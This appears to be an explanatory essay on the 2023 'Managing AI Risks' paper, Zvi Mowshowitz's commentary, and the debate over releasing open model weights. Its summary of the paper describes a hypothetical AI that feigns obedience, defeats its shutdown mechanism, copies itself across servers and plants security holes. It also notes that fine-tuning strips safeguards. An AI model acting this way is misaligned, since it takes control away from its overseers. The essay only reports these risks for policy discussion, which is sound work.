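# Zvi Mowshowitz on the "Managing AI Risks" paper and the open-weights debate, late 2023

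## The paper of October 2023 and how Mowshowitz read it

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. His newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is mainly about artificial intelligence, and since early 2023 he has written a long weekly post on the field's news. He quotes other people, often at length, and then gives his opinion. He warns readers that he trims and reformats quotations, mostly without marking the changes, and that he works too fast to check every fact. In *AI #132 Part 2*, he complained that his own rules require him to cover weak arguments too, so that his readers don't have to. The makers of *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution featuring Mowshowitz, call him the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle.

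Much of the debate Mowshowitz followed in late 2023 was about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without its maker. With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, the company keeps the weights and outsiders can use the model only through its service, as Tech Policy Press explains. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Most people in the debate called such models "open source", though strictly that term also requires open code and licence terms, and information about the data. Makers use training and filters as safeguards to make a model refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour, and it can remove those safeguards.

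In July 2023 Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 language models, free for research and most commercial use. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, so governments now had to ask whether they would let companies do the same with much stronger models. Then came a crowded ten days:

- 24 October: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 others published a paper on the risks of advanced AI.
- 26 October: Mowshowitz commented on it in his weekly post.
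- 30 October: President Biden signed an executive order on AI.
- 31 October: Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published a statement in defence of open models.
- 1 to 2 November: governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.

### Pace and harms

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* presents its argument in about four pages. Bengio and Hinton wrote it with colleagues including the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun of Meta, who publicly attacked their outlook.

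"Managing AI Risks" begins with the speed of AI progress. In 2019 the language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten; four years later such systems wrote software and produced photorealistic images. Companies were racing to build general systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work, and had the money to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. AI had also begun to help with its own development by writing code and collecting data. The authors see no reason for progress to stop at the human level, since programs had already passed it in protein folding and strategy games, and since software works faster than people and can run in millions of copies. They conclude that we must "take seriously the possibility" of general systems outperforming people in many critical domains within this decade or the next. This claim is modest because it gives no probability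 and covers a period that runs to the end of the 2030s.

The figure for training runs is based on a comparison between a large company's cash reserves and the cost of GPT-4. In a note to a revised preprint, Bengio and colleagues report that Alphabet held $113.8 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2022, and that OpenAI's chief executive had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. A hundredfold increase would therefore cost about $10 billion, less than a tenth of Alphabet's reserve, and a thousandfold increase would cost about $100 billion, nearly all of it.

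"Managing AI Risks" describes three kinds of harm. The first is social, as AI could deepen injustice, erode stability and weaken people's shared sense of what is true. The second is malicious use, such as large-scale crime or terrorism, automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance. The third is loss of control. The authors spend most of their space on it, and their argument has several steps.

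Companies were working on autonomous AI, systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. GPT-4 was not built that way, but developers had quickly adapted it to browse the web, carry out chemistry experiments and use other software. Nobody knew how to instil the right goals reliably, so an autonomous system might end up with undesirable ones by accident, or because someone malicious put them there. It could then win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, copy itself across servers as computer worms do, and plant security holes in the code it writes for others. If it were skilled enough at these things, it would be hard to stop.

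A second route requires no scheming. If AI becomes cheaper and faster than human workers, companies, governments and armies may have to give it important roles and cut back on human checking, or lose to rivals who do. "Managing AI Risks" warns that either route could end in "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity".

The evidence gets weaker as the argument proceeds. People had already adapted GPT-4 and released computer worms. But in 2023 the claim that a capable system would seek money or allies for its own ends rested on theory and a few early experiments, and the authors concede that researchers had seen some of the failures they fear only in theoretical models. The handover argument depends less on such theory because it requires only ordinary competition. Some critics thought that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination and misinformation. The authors answer that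 present and future harms often share mechanisms and remedies, so work on one helps with the other.

### Research and the one-third request

Bengio and colleagues doubt that greater capability alone will solve the technical problems. They list five areas for research:

- **Oversight and honesty.** Stronger systems get better at exploiting weak supervision, for instance by producing answers that are false but convincing.
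- **Robustness.** Systems behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training, or when someone feeds them hostile inputs.
- **Interpretability.** Researchers could test large models only by trial and error, without understanding their inner workings.
- **Risk evaluations.** Some abilities come to light only during training or well after release, so developers need ways to detect the dangerous ones earlier.
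- **Emerging challenges.** A future system might feign obedience, or find flaws in the mechanism meant to shut it down.

To pay for this, they ask major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* (Mukherjee, 2023) led with that number. The authors do not explain how they arrived at it. They describe the share as "comparable" to funding for capabilities, although a company that spent exactly a third on safety could still spend twice as much on everything else. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, noted that Bengio and Hinton had both earlier suggested a higher ratio, up to one to one. "Safety and ethical use" is also a broad category, and a company could get a good part of the way to one-third by relabelling work it already does.

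### The governance measures

The proposed measures get stricter as systems become more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues want governments to know what is happening with all frontier systems, meaning the few most powerful ones. Developers would register their models and report incidents, whistleblowers would have legal protection, and regulators would monitor supercomputer use. Regulators would also get access to these systems before deployment, to test whether they can replicate themselves, break into computers or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. Bengio and colleagues want to spare small and predictable models undue bureaucracy.

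For systems with hazardous capabilities, the authors also call for safety standards that depend on what the system can do, and legal liability for harms that its developer or owner could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could escape human control, they say governments must be ready to license development, pause it, mandate access controls and require information security that can withstand state-level hackers.

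Because laws take time, "Managing AI Risks" recommends that companies meanwhile publish if-then commitments, which set out the specific safety measures they will take if their systems turn out to have specific dangerous abilities. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had already described this idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely and when it would have to stop. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

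Little of this was new. TIME observed that the recommendations closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. The paper stood out for who had signed it. One co-author, commenting under a web copy, took pride in the mix of leading Western and Chinese academics and in the absence of authors from industry. But co-authors Pieter Abbeel and Shai Shalev-Shwartz did hold industry posts, Abbeel as president of a robotics company and Shalev-Shwartz as chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driving systems. Abbeel had declined to sign the year's earlier open letters and told TIME that the cautious optimism of this one suited him better.

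Licensing drew the sharpest objection. Critics warned of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. They argued that large companies could afford a licence and small ones couldn't. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", because the burden would fall only on whoever builds the largest and most capable models. Russell pointed out that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of new cafes and restaurants still open every year. Bengio's reply works for a start-up with a small model but is weaker for a newcomer who wants to compete at the frontier, who would have to pay for a licence too.

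"Managing AI Risks" does not discuss the release of model weights, and neither "weights" nor "open source" appears in its argument. The closest it comes is a call for access controls and for security against state-level hackers, both only for exceptionally capable future systems. The authors do not draw the obvious inference that a model too dangerous for a foreign state to steal is presumably too dangerous to post online, where that state could download it. A reader could agree with every line of the paper without having settled on a view about Llama 2.

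The authors attached a policy supplement with more detail. According to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* (2023), its proposals include a licensing and registry system for frontier models and the power for regulators to audit and pause development. BetaKit names only some of the measures, and none of those is a rule about release. A more direct statement came a week later from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists that Bengio, Yao, Russell and their co-author Ya-Qin Zhang had convened at Ditchley Park in England. According to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the participants wanted mandatory registration, a measure well short of a ban, for models above a certain capability, including "open-source copies and derivatives".

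### What Mowshowitz made of it

Mowshowitz wrote a few sentences about the paper on 26 October, in a post mostly about other things. He mistakenly called it an open letter. TIME had made the same mistake and corrected it on the day of publication.

Mowshowitz was friendly towards the paper, if a little bored by it. He thought it was worth sending to people who need to understand the basic case, but assumed his own readers already knew every fact, argument and suggestion in it. He had seen very positive reactions, but from people who already agreed, and he found it hard to tell whether the paper would persuade anyone else. His doubt was fair, given that he had already seen two other prominent statements on AI risk that year.

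Mowshowitz approved of the proposals as solid, concrete and in line with most good incremental ideas, and added, "As usual, insufficient, but a good place to start." He did not say what would have been sufficient. He also did not go through the measures one by one, so he gave no opinion on the one-third share or on licensing as the paper frames it.

He had more to say about a companion article in TIME by Bengio and Daniel Privitera, who argued that society can have progress, safety and democracy without having to choose among them. Mowshowitz thought all their proposals were good, including a large joint research effort on trustworthy AI, a global agreement on minimal binding rules, and monitoring of computing power. He worried that whoever ran the research effort might not be able to tell a promising safety idea from a bad one, and that "democratic" could mean government oversight or something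 much closer to following public opinion in detail. Above all, he rejected their premise, writing that one can have some of all three but not without sacrifice, because everything is a trade-off.

Elsewhere in the post he discussed other topics that the paper covers. He judged current responsible scaling policies, the existing form of if-then commitment, to be better than nothing but closer to IOUs than to finished policies, and he feared that companies might use them as cover for rapid and dangerous scaling. He also reviewed a Google DeepMind paper on evaluating AI systems and complained that it had no category for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. He did not make this complaint about Bengio and colleagues, who explicitly name extinction as a risk.

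The DeepMind paper also led him to discuss open models. He noted that a company can withdraw a closed model that misbehaves, but that one has to judge an open model, such as the coming Llama 3, by everything it could ever do. He suggested that a developer could perhaps release a model that passes even that test. He did not fault Bengio and colleagues for leaving the subject out of their paper, and seems not to have mentioned the omission.

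### The *Science* version and what came of the requests

In the revised preprint, Bengio and colleagues put the onus on companies to show that their plans keep risks below an acceptable level. They also wanted governments to be ready to halt the deployment of exceptionally capable systems as well as their development. *Science* published the final version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, online on 20 May 2024, the day before the second AI summit opened in Seoul. Trevor Darrell had joined as the 25th author, and Kahneman had died that spring.

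The new text has figures on the growth of training budgets, hardware and algorithms, and an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. The larger changes, set out in the University of Oxford's press release *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, are in governance. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, of the kind common in aviation, that a system will not cause harm. Strict rules would take effect automatically once AI reached certain capability milestones, and relax if progress slowed, so people who disagree about the speed of progress could support the same rule. The paper also compares the $10 million annual budget of the US AI Safety Institute with the $6.7 billion of the Food and Drug Administration, and Bengio and colleagues now want outside auditors to be able to examine a model's internals. The paper keeps the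 one-third share and still does not address releasing weights, although one author, Frank Hutter, used the press release to ask for a low barrier to research on "less capable open-source AI systems".

By late 2026 the if-then commitments had spread furthest. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers policies from developers including NVIDIA, Cohere, xAI and Magic. The policies differ considerably, and some rely heavily on benchmark scores. *Managing AI Risks* had called for detailed commitments under independent scrutiny, and a company that writes its own thresholds only partly meets that standard.

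Governments have acted unevenly on the paper's requests. The European Union's AI Act, still in negotiation when the paper came out, now covers several of them by requiring makers of the most capable general models to notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In the United States the nearest equivalent, a reporting duty in the executive order, ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In mid-2026 a contributor to Tech Policy Press was still urging Congress to make risk assessment before deployment permanent and mandatory, including for open-weight models. Licensing, a much stronger measure, is even further off. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any company spends a third of its research budget on safety, but in 2024 Gillian Hadfield, one of the authors, said the laboratories were spending far less on safety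 than on capabilities.

The paper did not address when or how developers should release advanced models openly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of practice in the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, found no commonly adopted standards for making that decision.

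## LeCun's public disputes with Hinton, Bengio and others

Yann LeCun was already disputing Bengio and Hinton's views before their paper came out. In 2023 he was Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, and he had once worked with Bengio at Bell Labs. The dispute moved from a Senate hearing to Facebook and then to X, and press reports sometimes confused who was responding to whom.

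### From the Senate to X

On 19 September LeCun appeared before the US Senate's intelligence committee. In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he named safety and access as the two defining issues for AI. He argued that sharing current models openly helps with both, because outsiders can find and fix flaws and businesses get tools they could not build themselves. He also argued that openness would let the United States improve its models faster than its adversaries could obtain and build on them, but added that not every model can or should be open.

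In contrast, the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, had opened the hearing by warning that releasing the weights of highly capable models helps foreign governments just as it helps start-ups and hobbyists (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

In that week's post, Mowshowitz called open release "the worst thing you can do" and complained that LeCun's statement repeated standard talking points without addressing the reasons against it. He mocked the claim about adversaries by saying that they know how to copy and paste, but gave LeCun credit for supporting international safety standards and conceding that some models should stay closed. The complaint is mostly fair, because LeCun mentions phishing and misinformation in his written statement but not that users can remove a released model's safeguards. The joke is less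 fair, because LeCun could reply that a country developing new models stays ahead of one that copies them.

LeCun and Bengio argued on Facebook over a weekend in mid-October, shortly before the paper came out. LeCun had called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists who trust the technology to speak up. According to VentureBeat, Bengio replied that we still don't know how to design powerful systems that are safe, and compared open release of such systems to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun rejected the comparison, arguing that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. That is a weak answer, since the purpose of a tool does not limit what other people do with it. He also said plenty of money was already going into safety.

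In an interview the same month, LeCun said that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airliners before anyone had invented them. Gizmodo quotes him saying that people who call for regulation want "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety".

On Sunday 29 October, LeCun published the post on X that made the dispute famous. In its opening lines, which DailyAI reproduced, he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". He was addressing Max Tegmark, the physicist whose Future of Life Institute had organised that spring's call for a pause in AI development. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reported that he was addressing Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, but in the longer text copied into the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, he lists those three by first name next to a "you",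 so he was writing to somebody else.

In the longer text, LeCun accused the three executives of lobbying and separately accused Tegmark and the professors of "fear-mongering campaigns" that gave the lobbyists ammunition.

Hinton's best-known reply was to Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, rather than to LeCun. Ng had told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Hinton answered on X that Ng was alleging a conspiracy, and cited his own departure from Google as evidence against it: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat," as quoted in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). LeCun joined in after this, replying that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to lock up research to protect their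 business.

Hassabis answered LeCun on 31 October. In NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and denied that DeepMind wanted regulatory capture. Bengio responded in an interview on 2 November. By then Hinton had also mocked LeCun directly, comparing open source AI to open-sourcing nuclear weapons, according to Streetbeat (2023). Hinton and LeCun disagreed again in late November.

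### How far AI is from human ability

LeCun makes several arguments, and one can accept some without the others. The first concerns the state of the technology. He told the Senate that language models had surprised him but had limited ability to reason, and that even the best systems were far from human intelligence. He said a child easily learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, but no robot could. In October he said regulating for existential risk made no sense when no system could learn as well as a cat.

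Bengio agreed with much of this. He had said before that current systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk. In Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), he says that LeCun thinks human-level AI could plausibly be a few years to a few decades away, and that he agrees with that timeline. So the two disagreed less about the technology than about what to do before human-level AI arrives.

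Hinton disputed more of the premise, since he thinks language models understand what they are doing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* records that he lectured on the question in Toronto two days before LeCun's post. Even if LeCun is right on that question, this is little comfort, because "Managing AI Risks" was mainly about systems that might arrive by the end of the 2030s. LeCun's remark about reasoning is also out of date, since language models now reason far better than they did in 2023.

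### Whether machines can be built to obey

LeCun doesn't expect to control a superhuman system with today's methods. He wants a different kind of machine, which he calls objective-driven AI. It would use an internal model of the world to predict the results of different actions. It would score each result against the task a person has set and against fixed guardrails, such as not hurting anyone nearby, and carry out the plan with the best score. LeCun (2024), in slides for a Harvard lecture, describes the systems he wants as safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." A language model acquires its restraint in training, and a clever prompt can sometimes get round it.

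LeCun also thinks that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Evolution gave some humans that wish, but he sees no need for engineers to give it to machines.

In his post of early November, Mowshowitz reproduced a message from the AI researcher Sherjil Ozair attacking this kind of view. Ozair quoted two claims, that AI systems will be unable to violate our guardrails "by construction" and that they will stay under control because "their primary objective will be to be subservient to us". He called such ideas naive and outdated but gave no argument against them. Mowshowitz added only that this was a periodic reminder, ideally the last one. Neither man said who had written the quoted sentences. They are probably LeCun's or a near paraphrase, because they closely match his position, which Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* also summarises as "safe by construction".

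A guardrail such as "don't hurt anyone" has to be expressed in terms that a machine can compute, and the machine's model of the world has to predict harm correctly. A planner that searches hard for high-scoring actions will also tend to find cases where the score is wrong. Anyone who has the weights and code can remove the guardrail. Some routes to disaster also don't require a machine that seeks power. "Managing AI Risks" argues that competition could lead people to hand over control themselves.

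LeCun expects engineers to solve such problems gradually. In an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says that nobody would have put a thousand people on an untested transatlantic jet, and that airliners became very safe through decades of careful engineering. The comparison helps his case less than it seems to, because airliners became safe under strict regulators who could ground a type of aircraft after a crash. LeCun accepts regulation of products but objects to regulation of research. Published weights are both a product and research, and nobody can withdraw them from use as a regulator can an airliner.

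In his reply, Bengio put the burden of proof on LeCun. He told Business Insider that LeCun could not know there was no problem, because "nobody knows", and that it was dangerous to claim there was none without strong evidence. Hardly any new technology could meet that standard of proof. Bengio can ask for it here only because he thinks the stakes are so high, and LeCun denies that they are.

### A few companies in control

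LeCun thinks the greater danger is political. He expects people to get most of their information through AI systems. If regulation ends open source AI, he wrote, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China will control people's "entire digital diet", with grim consequences for democracy and cultural diversity. He said this prospect kept him up at night, a phrase Bengio used the same week about the risks of AI itself. LeCun wants AI platforms to grow as Wikipedia did, through contributions from everywhere.

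Bengio called concentration of power "the number two problem", after existential risk, and wanted governments to listen to independent voices as well as companies. Hassabis saw access as part of the problem, because bad actors can repurpose a general technology. Hinton made a similar point more crudely by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Nobody would try to break up a monopoly on nuclear weapons by giving everyone a bomb. But the comparison only holds if AI models are, or soon will be, that dangerous. If they are no more dangerous than other powerful software, LeCun is right to put concentration of power first.

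Open release is also a weaker remedy than LeCun suggests. Anyone could adapt Llama 2, but few organisations could have paid to train it, and Meta could stop releasing its models at any time. His prediction that control by a few companies would inevitably follow if the campaigns succeeded is still untested, because the licensing that Bengio and Hinton asked for has not been introduced.

### Who gains from the warnings

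The accusation of regulatory capture varied in severity. Ng's version implied bad faith. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, described belief in existential risk as a "quasi-religious ideology" that big companies use to promote their products. LeCun was milder than his reputation suggests. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that he had never used the word "lying" and that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried". He still thought they were wrong and accused them of a superiority complex.

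Mowshowitz took up the accusation the following week, while discussing a Politico profile of Bruce Reed, who was in charge of AI policy at the White House. He separated three objections to regulation: that rules might strangle the industry, as they have strangled others; that they might come too early, before anyone knows what the technology will be; and that the warnings might be a ploy by established companies to capture the regulators. He said he shared the first two concerns and thought them reasonable. But the accusation of a ploy had never made much sense to him and contradicted his own experience. He also found it hard to reconcile with Reed's role, since the profile portrayed Reed as deeply worried about the power of big technology companies.

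He is right about the strong form of the accusation. Hinton gave up a job at Google before he spoke out, and Bengio was a university professor. But others could still profit from the rules they sincerely want. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Preachers supported the bans on principle, and bootleggers supported them because they brought in customers. An AI company could likewise gain from a licensing law that honest scientists want for safety, which is close to what LeCun meant by "inadvertently".

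Mowshowitz conceded most of this. He wrote that of course Google and Microsoft were trying to tilt the rules in their favour, and that it would not be surprising if measures against big companies ended up helping them. He rejected the idea that regulatory capture was the central aim, and that everyone who warned of danger was lying, deluded or bought. LeCun in his more careful moments did not believe that either, so the two men disagreed more about the danger itself than about how companies behave.

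Whether regulation favours rich companies depends on the rule. Licensing may favour them, as the paper's critics said, but a reporting duty that applies only to the very largest training runs falls on those companies first. Even a rule that favours them may be worth having if the danger is real.

The Decoder suggested that Meta might want Llama to become a standard on which others build, as Android did for Google, although it thought LeCun's views were sincere. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) observed that technology leaders were calling for regulation while lobbying hard for rules that suited them. Meta likewise had an interest in being free to release its models.

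### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta to start his own company, and he still thinks language models are a dead end. As he was leaving, he called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Hassabis replied on X that he was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. The two agreed more closely at Davos in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that both, speaking separately, said the language models of the day were not a path to human-level intelligence. LeCun still disagrees with Bengio about risk. In *Safety vs Innovation*, an account of a discussion with both men, Daou (2026) found their divergence more compelling than their agreement.

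Despite these disputes, Digital Watch reports LeCun as saying that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably through designs other than today's language models. That is well within the period that Bengio and Hinton gave in "Managing AI Risks".

LeCun's confidence about safety therefore concerns machines that nobody has built yet. The models companies release today are mostly language models, whose safeguards depend on the fine-tuning he does not want to rely on. In 2023 he could answer that such models were too limited to pose a serious threat, but that answer gets weaker as they improve, even if they never reach human level.

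## The Mozilla statement and the letter on the executive order

In the week after his post on X, LeCun signed two public texts defending open models. The first, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, came out on 31 October and covered AI policy in general. The second was a letter to President Biden about his executive order. Mowshowitz answered the letter at length. He may never have answered the Mozilla statement directly, and he doesn't mention it in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, his post collecting responses to the order.

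### What the Mozilla signatories agreed on

The statement, about a page long, opens with a call for openness, transparency and broad access. The signatories concede that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. But they say the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. They call it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm. They also warn that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition.

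The Mozilla statement's requests are mild. It calls for investment in a range of approaches, from open source to open science, to support independent research on risks, help regulators monitor large AI systems and make it easier for new companies to enter the field. It doesn't oppose any particular law, define "open" or say whether a developer should ever withhold a model's weights.

This vagueness let an unusual mix of people sign. They included LeCun, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral and Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose employers all had a business interest in open models. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who are better known for criticising the technology industry, also signed. So did the digital ministers of France and Taiwan and two researchers from Mila, the Montreal institute that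 Bengio founded. The signatories say they hold different views on how developers should manage and release open source AI, so we can infer little about any one person's position from their signature.

Wodecki (2023), in *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit*, counted about 150 signatures on the Mozilla statement on 2 November. It had more than 1,500 a week after publication, and the total later reached 1,821. Wodecki also reported that Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, wanted "a very high bar" for any restriction on open source.

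Mark Surman, the head of the Mozilla Foundation, and a fellow signatory gave their reasons in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI*. They thought news coverage had offered a choice between unbridled optimism and existential fear, and they wanted a practical position between the two, based on regulation, open markets and open source. They criticized the Bletchley summit for relying too much on companies regulating themselves, and they welcomed much of Biden's order. But they rejected licensing for language models, quoting the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who thought it would increase concentration and might worsen the risks.

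Their claim about scrutiny matters most for safety, but their evidence for it is thin. They say that open source has already caught critical bugs in the tools that AI developers use. Those tools are ordinary software, so their maintainers can fix a bug and send everyone the new version. A flaw in published weights is harder to deal with, because the old copies still work and a malicious user has no reason to update. Outside researchers do learn things from open weights that they could not learn through a company's service, but this shows only that access helps research, not that release makes the world safer on balance.

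The statement also attacks a position that few people held, since hardly anyone argued that secrecy was the *only* protection society needed.

### What Biden's order required

The second text was about specific legal wording. Under the executive order, a "dual-use foundation model" was a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. It also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples of such a threat:

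1. substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
2. enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting security holes automatically;
3. evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model met the definition even if its maker had added safeguards against such uses.

Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training runs, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of any safety tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise technical standard, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

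The threshold was far above the computation used to train any open model of the time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or fragment of text. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. That comes to about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold, so Llama 2 did not have to be reported even though it was large enough to meet the definition.

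The order did not restrict the release of weights. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on the subject and make recommendations, a process that Surman and his co-author praised. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which ran the consultation, published its conclusions in July 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the agency saw no need for restrictions at that point.

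Mowshowitz thought the reporting duty was very light and asked what would be hard about it for a company already spending so much on computing power. A company could technically comply by writing that it had run no safety tests, or that it protected the weights by posting them on a file-sharing site. He granted that this would look bad, but thought that was what being open source meant.

Mowshowitz, a prominent supporter of the executive order, called slippery-slope arguments usually valid and the right reason to worry about it. He thought the government might have to lower the reporting threshold over time, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Some people feared that the reporting duty was a first step towards a ban on releasing model weights. Mowshowitz said he would favour such a ban for models that need to be secure.

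### The letter and the question of breadth

According to Press Herald, Andreessen Horowitz, where Martin Casado is a general partner, sent the letter to Biden, and the signatories included Mensch, Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen, LeCun and the economist Tyler Cowen also signed. *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023), a summary by an engineer who also signed, lists the letter's main concerns as the order's broad definitions and the danger of restricting open source. The signatories argued that openness exposes biases and vulnerabilities that can stay hidden in closed models, and they asked to keep talking with the administration.

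Mowshowitz discussed the letter in his weekly post of early November. He considered it a great improvement on most advocacy for open source, especially what Andreessen and LeCun had written before. He also agreed with one complaint, about the order's definition of "artificial intelligence." The order took the definition from a 2020 law, and he thought the wording was both too broad and full of loopholes. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, gave a good example in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*: a spreadsheet that gives buy and sell advice from stock prices would qualify as AI.

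He was much less sympathetic to the complaint that "dual-use foundation model" was also too broad. He asked which of the definition's three examples the signatories objected to, and whether they wanted to be free to make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, enable powerful cyberattacks, or build systems that evade human control. He noted that they neither answered this nor proposed their own definition.

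The question works well in a debate but isn't quite fair, because the three items were only examples. The general phrase before them, about a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, could cover much more. A model also counted if somebody could *easily modify* it to do these things, so a company that publishes weights would have to answer for what strangers might later do to its model. Mowshowitz thinks it should, but a small company could object to that wording without wanting to help anyone build a weapon.

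Sinofsky came closer to a direct answer. He accepted that the listed dangers were legitimate concerns but argued that even inferior language models, and the internet itself, already posed all of them, so the definition would cover everything. He wondered how an encyclopedia could have been created under such a rule. But when he quoted the first example, he left out the words about *substantially lowering the barrier* for non-experts. Those words largely answer his objection, since an encyclopedia that everyone already owns doesn't lower the barrier any further. His objection is stronger against the other two examples, which contain no such comparison.

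### Three options, and a possible fourth

The letter also claimed that if regulators require developers to show their models are safe, a handful of big technology companies will dominate the field. Mowshowitz replied "huge if true". He took the claim to mean that nobody else can afford to prove a model safe, and said this leaves three choices: let only the big companies build advanced models, let everyone build them without proof of safety, or let nobody build them for now. He thought the signatories favoured the second because they hated the first, and would probably hate the third even more. He argued that if the models could cause a catastrophe, the second option is out and the real debate is between the other two. He found much to say for letting nobody build them.

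The argument holds only if the models are dangerous, and Casado denied that they were. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, he described the warnings about human extinction as resting on minimal or no data, and worried that they would produce misguided rules. For somebody who believes this, the second option is how the software industry has always worked. But the order defined the models it covered as ones that pose a serious risk, and by Mowshowitz's account, the people who wrote the letter expected small companies to build models that met that definition. It is harder to deny that a model is dangerous while asking for permission to build it under that description.

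Other defenders of open models favored a fourth option, regulating what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. Ng argued for this in *Keep Open Source Free* (2023). *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, recommends rules for high-risk applications because such rules address real harms and make the people most responsible for them liable. This works well for a bank that uses AI to assess loans, because the bank is easy to locate and has a regulator.

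Mowshowitz thought rules on how people use models would fail for the most capable systems. Once the weights are public, he wrote, people will do whatever the model makes possible, and telling them not to won't stop them. Enforcing such rules would also mean checking every command that anyone gives to a general enough model, which is far more intrusive than monitoring a few enormous training runs. The libertarians among his opponents ought to worry about that intrusion. The comparison is weaker if training a dangerous model becomes cheap, since regulators would then have to monitor many ordinary computers as well.

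Towards the end of his reply, Mowshowitz wrote more harshly that champions of open source want a free pass, and that he never saw "such people" mention a downside except to dismiss it. The Mozilla statement, which LeCun had signed days earlier, does acknowledge downsides, though only briefly. Mowshowitz saw much value in past open source software and much potential for it in the future, provided it stayed away from sufficiently advanced models.

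### Competition and concentrated power

The best answer to Mowshowitz's three options is that the first, in which only big companies build advanced models, is also dangerous. His opponents argued this on economic and political grounds.

The economic form is about who can enter the market. Press Herald noted that companies were using open models to build products without paying Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned governments not to "preemptively anoint winners" through rules only the largest firms could meet. Sinofsky imagined a 1970s government so afraid of databases that only IBM could build large ones, under rules IBM had helped write.

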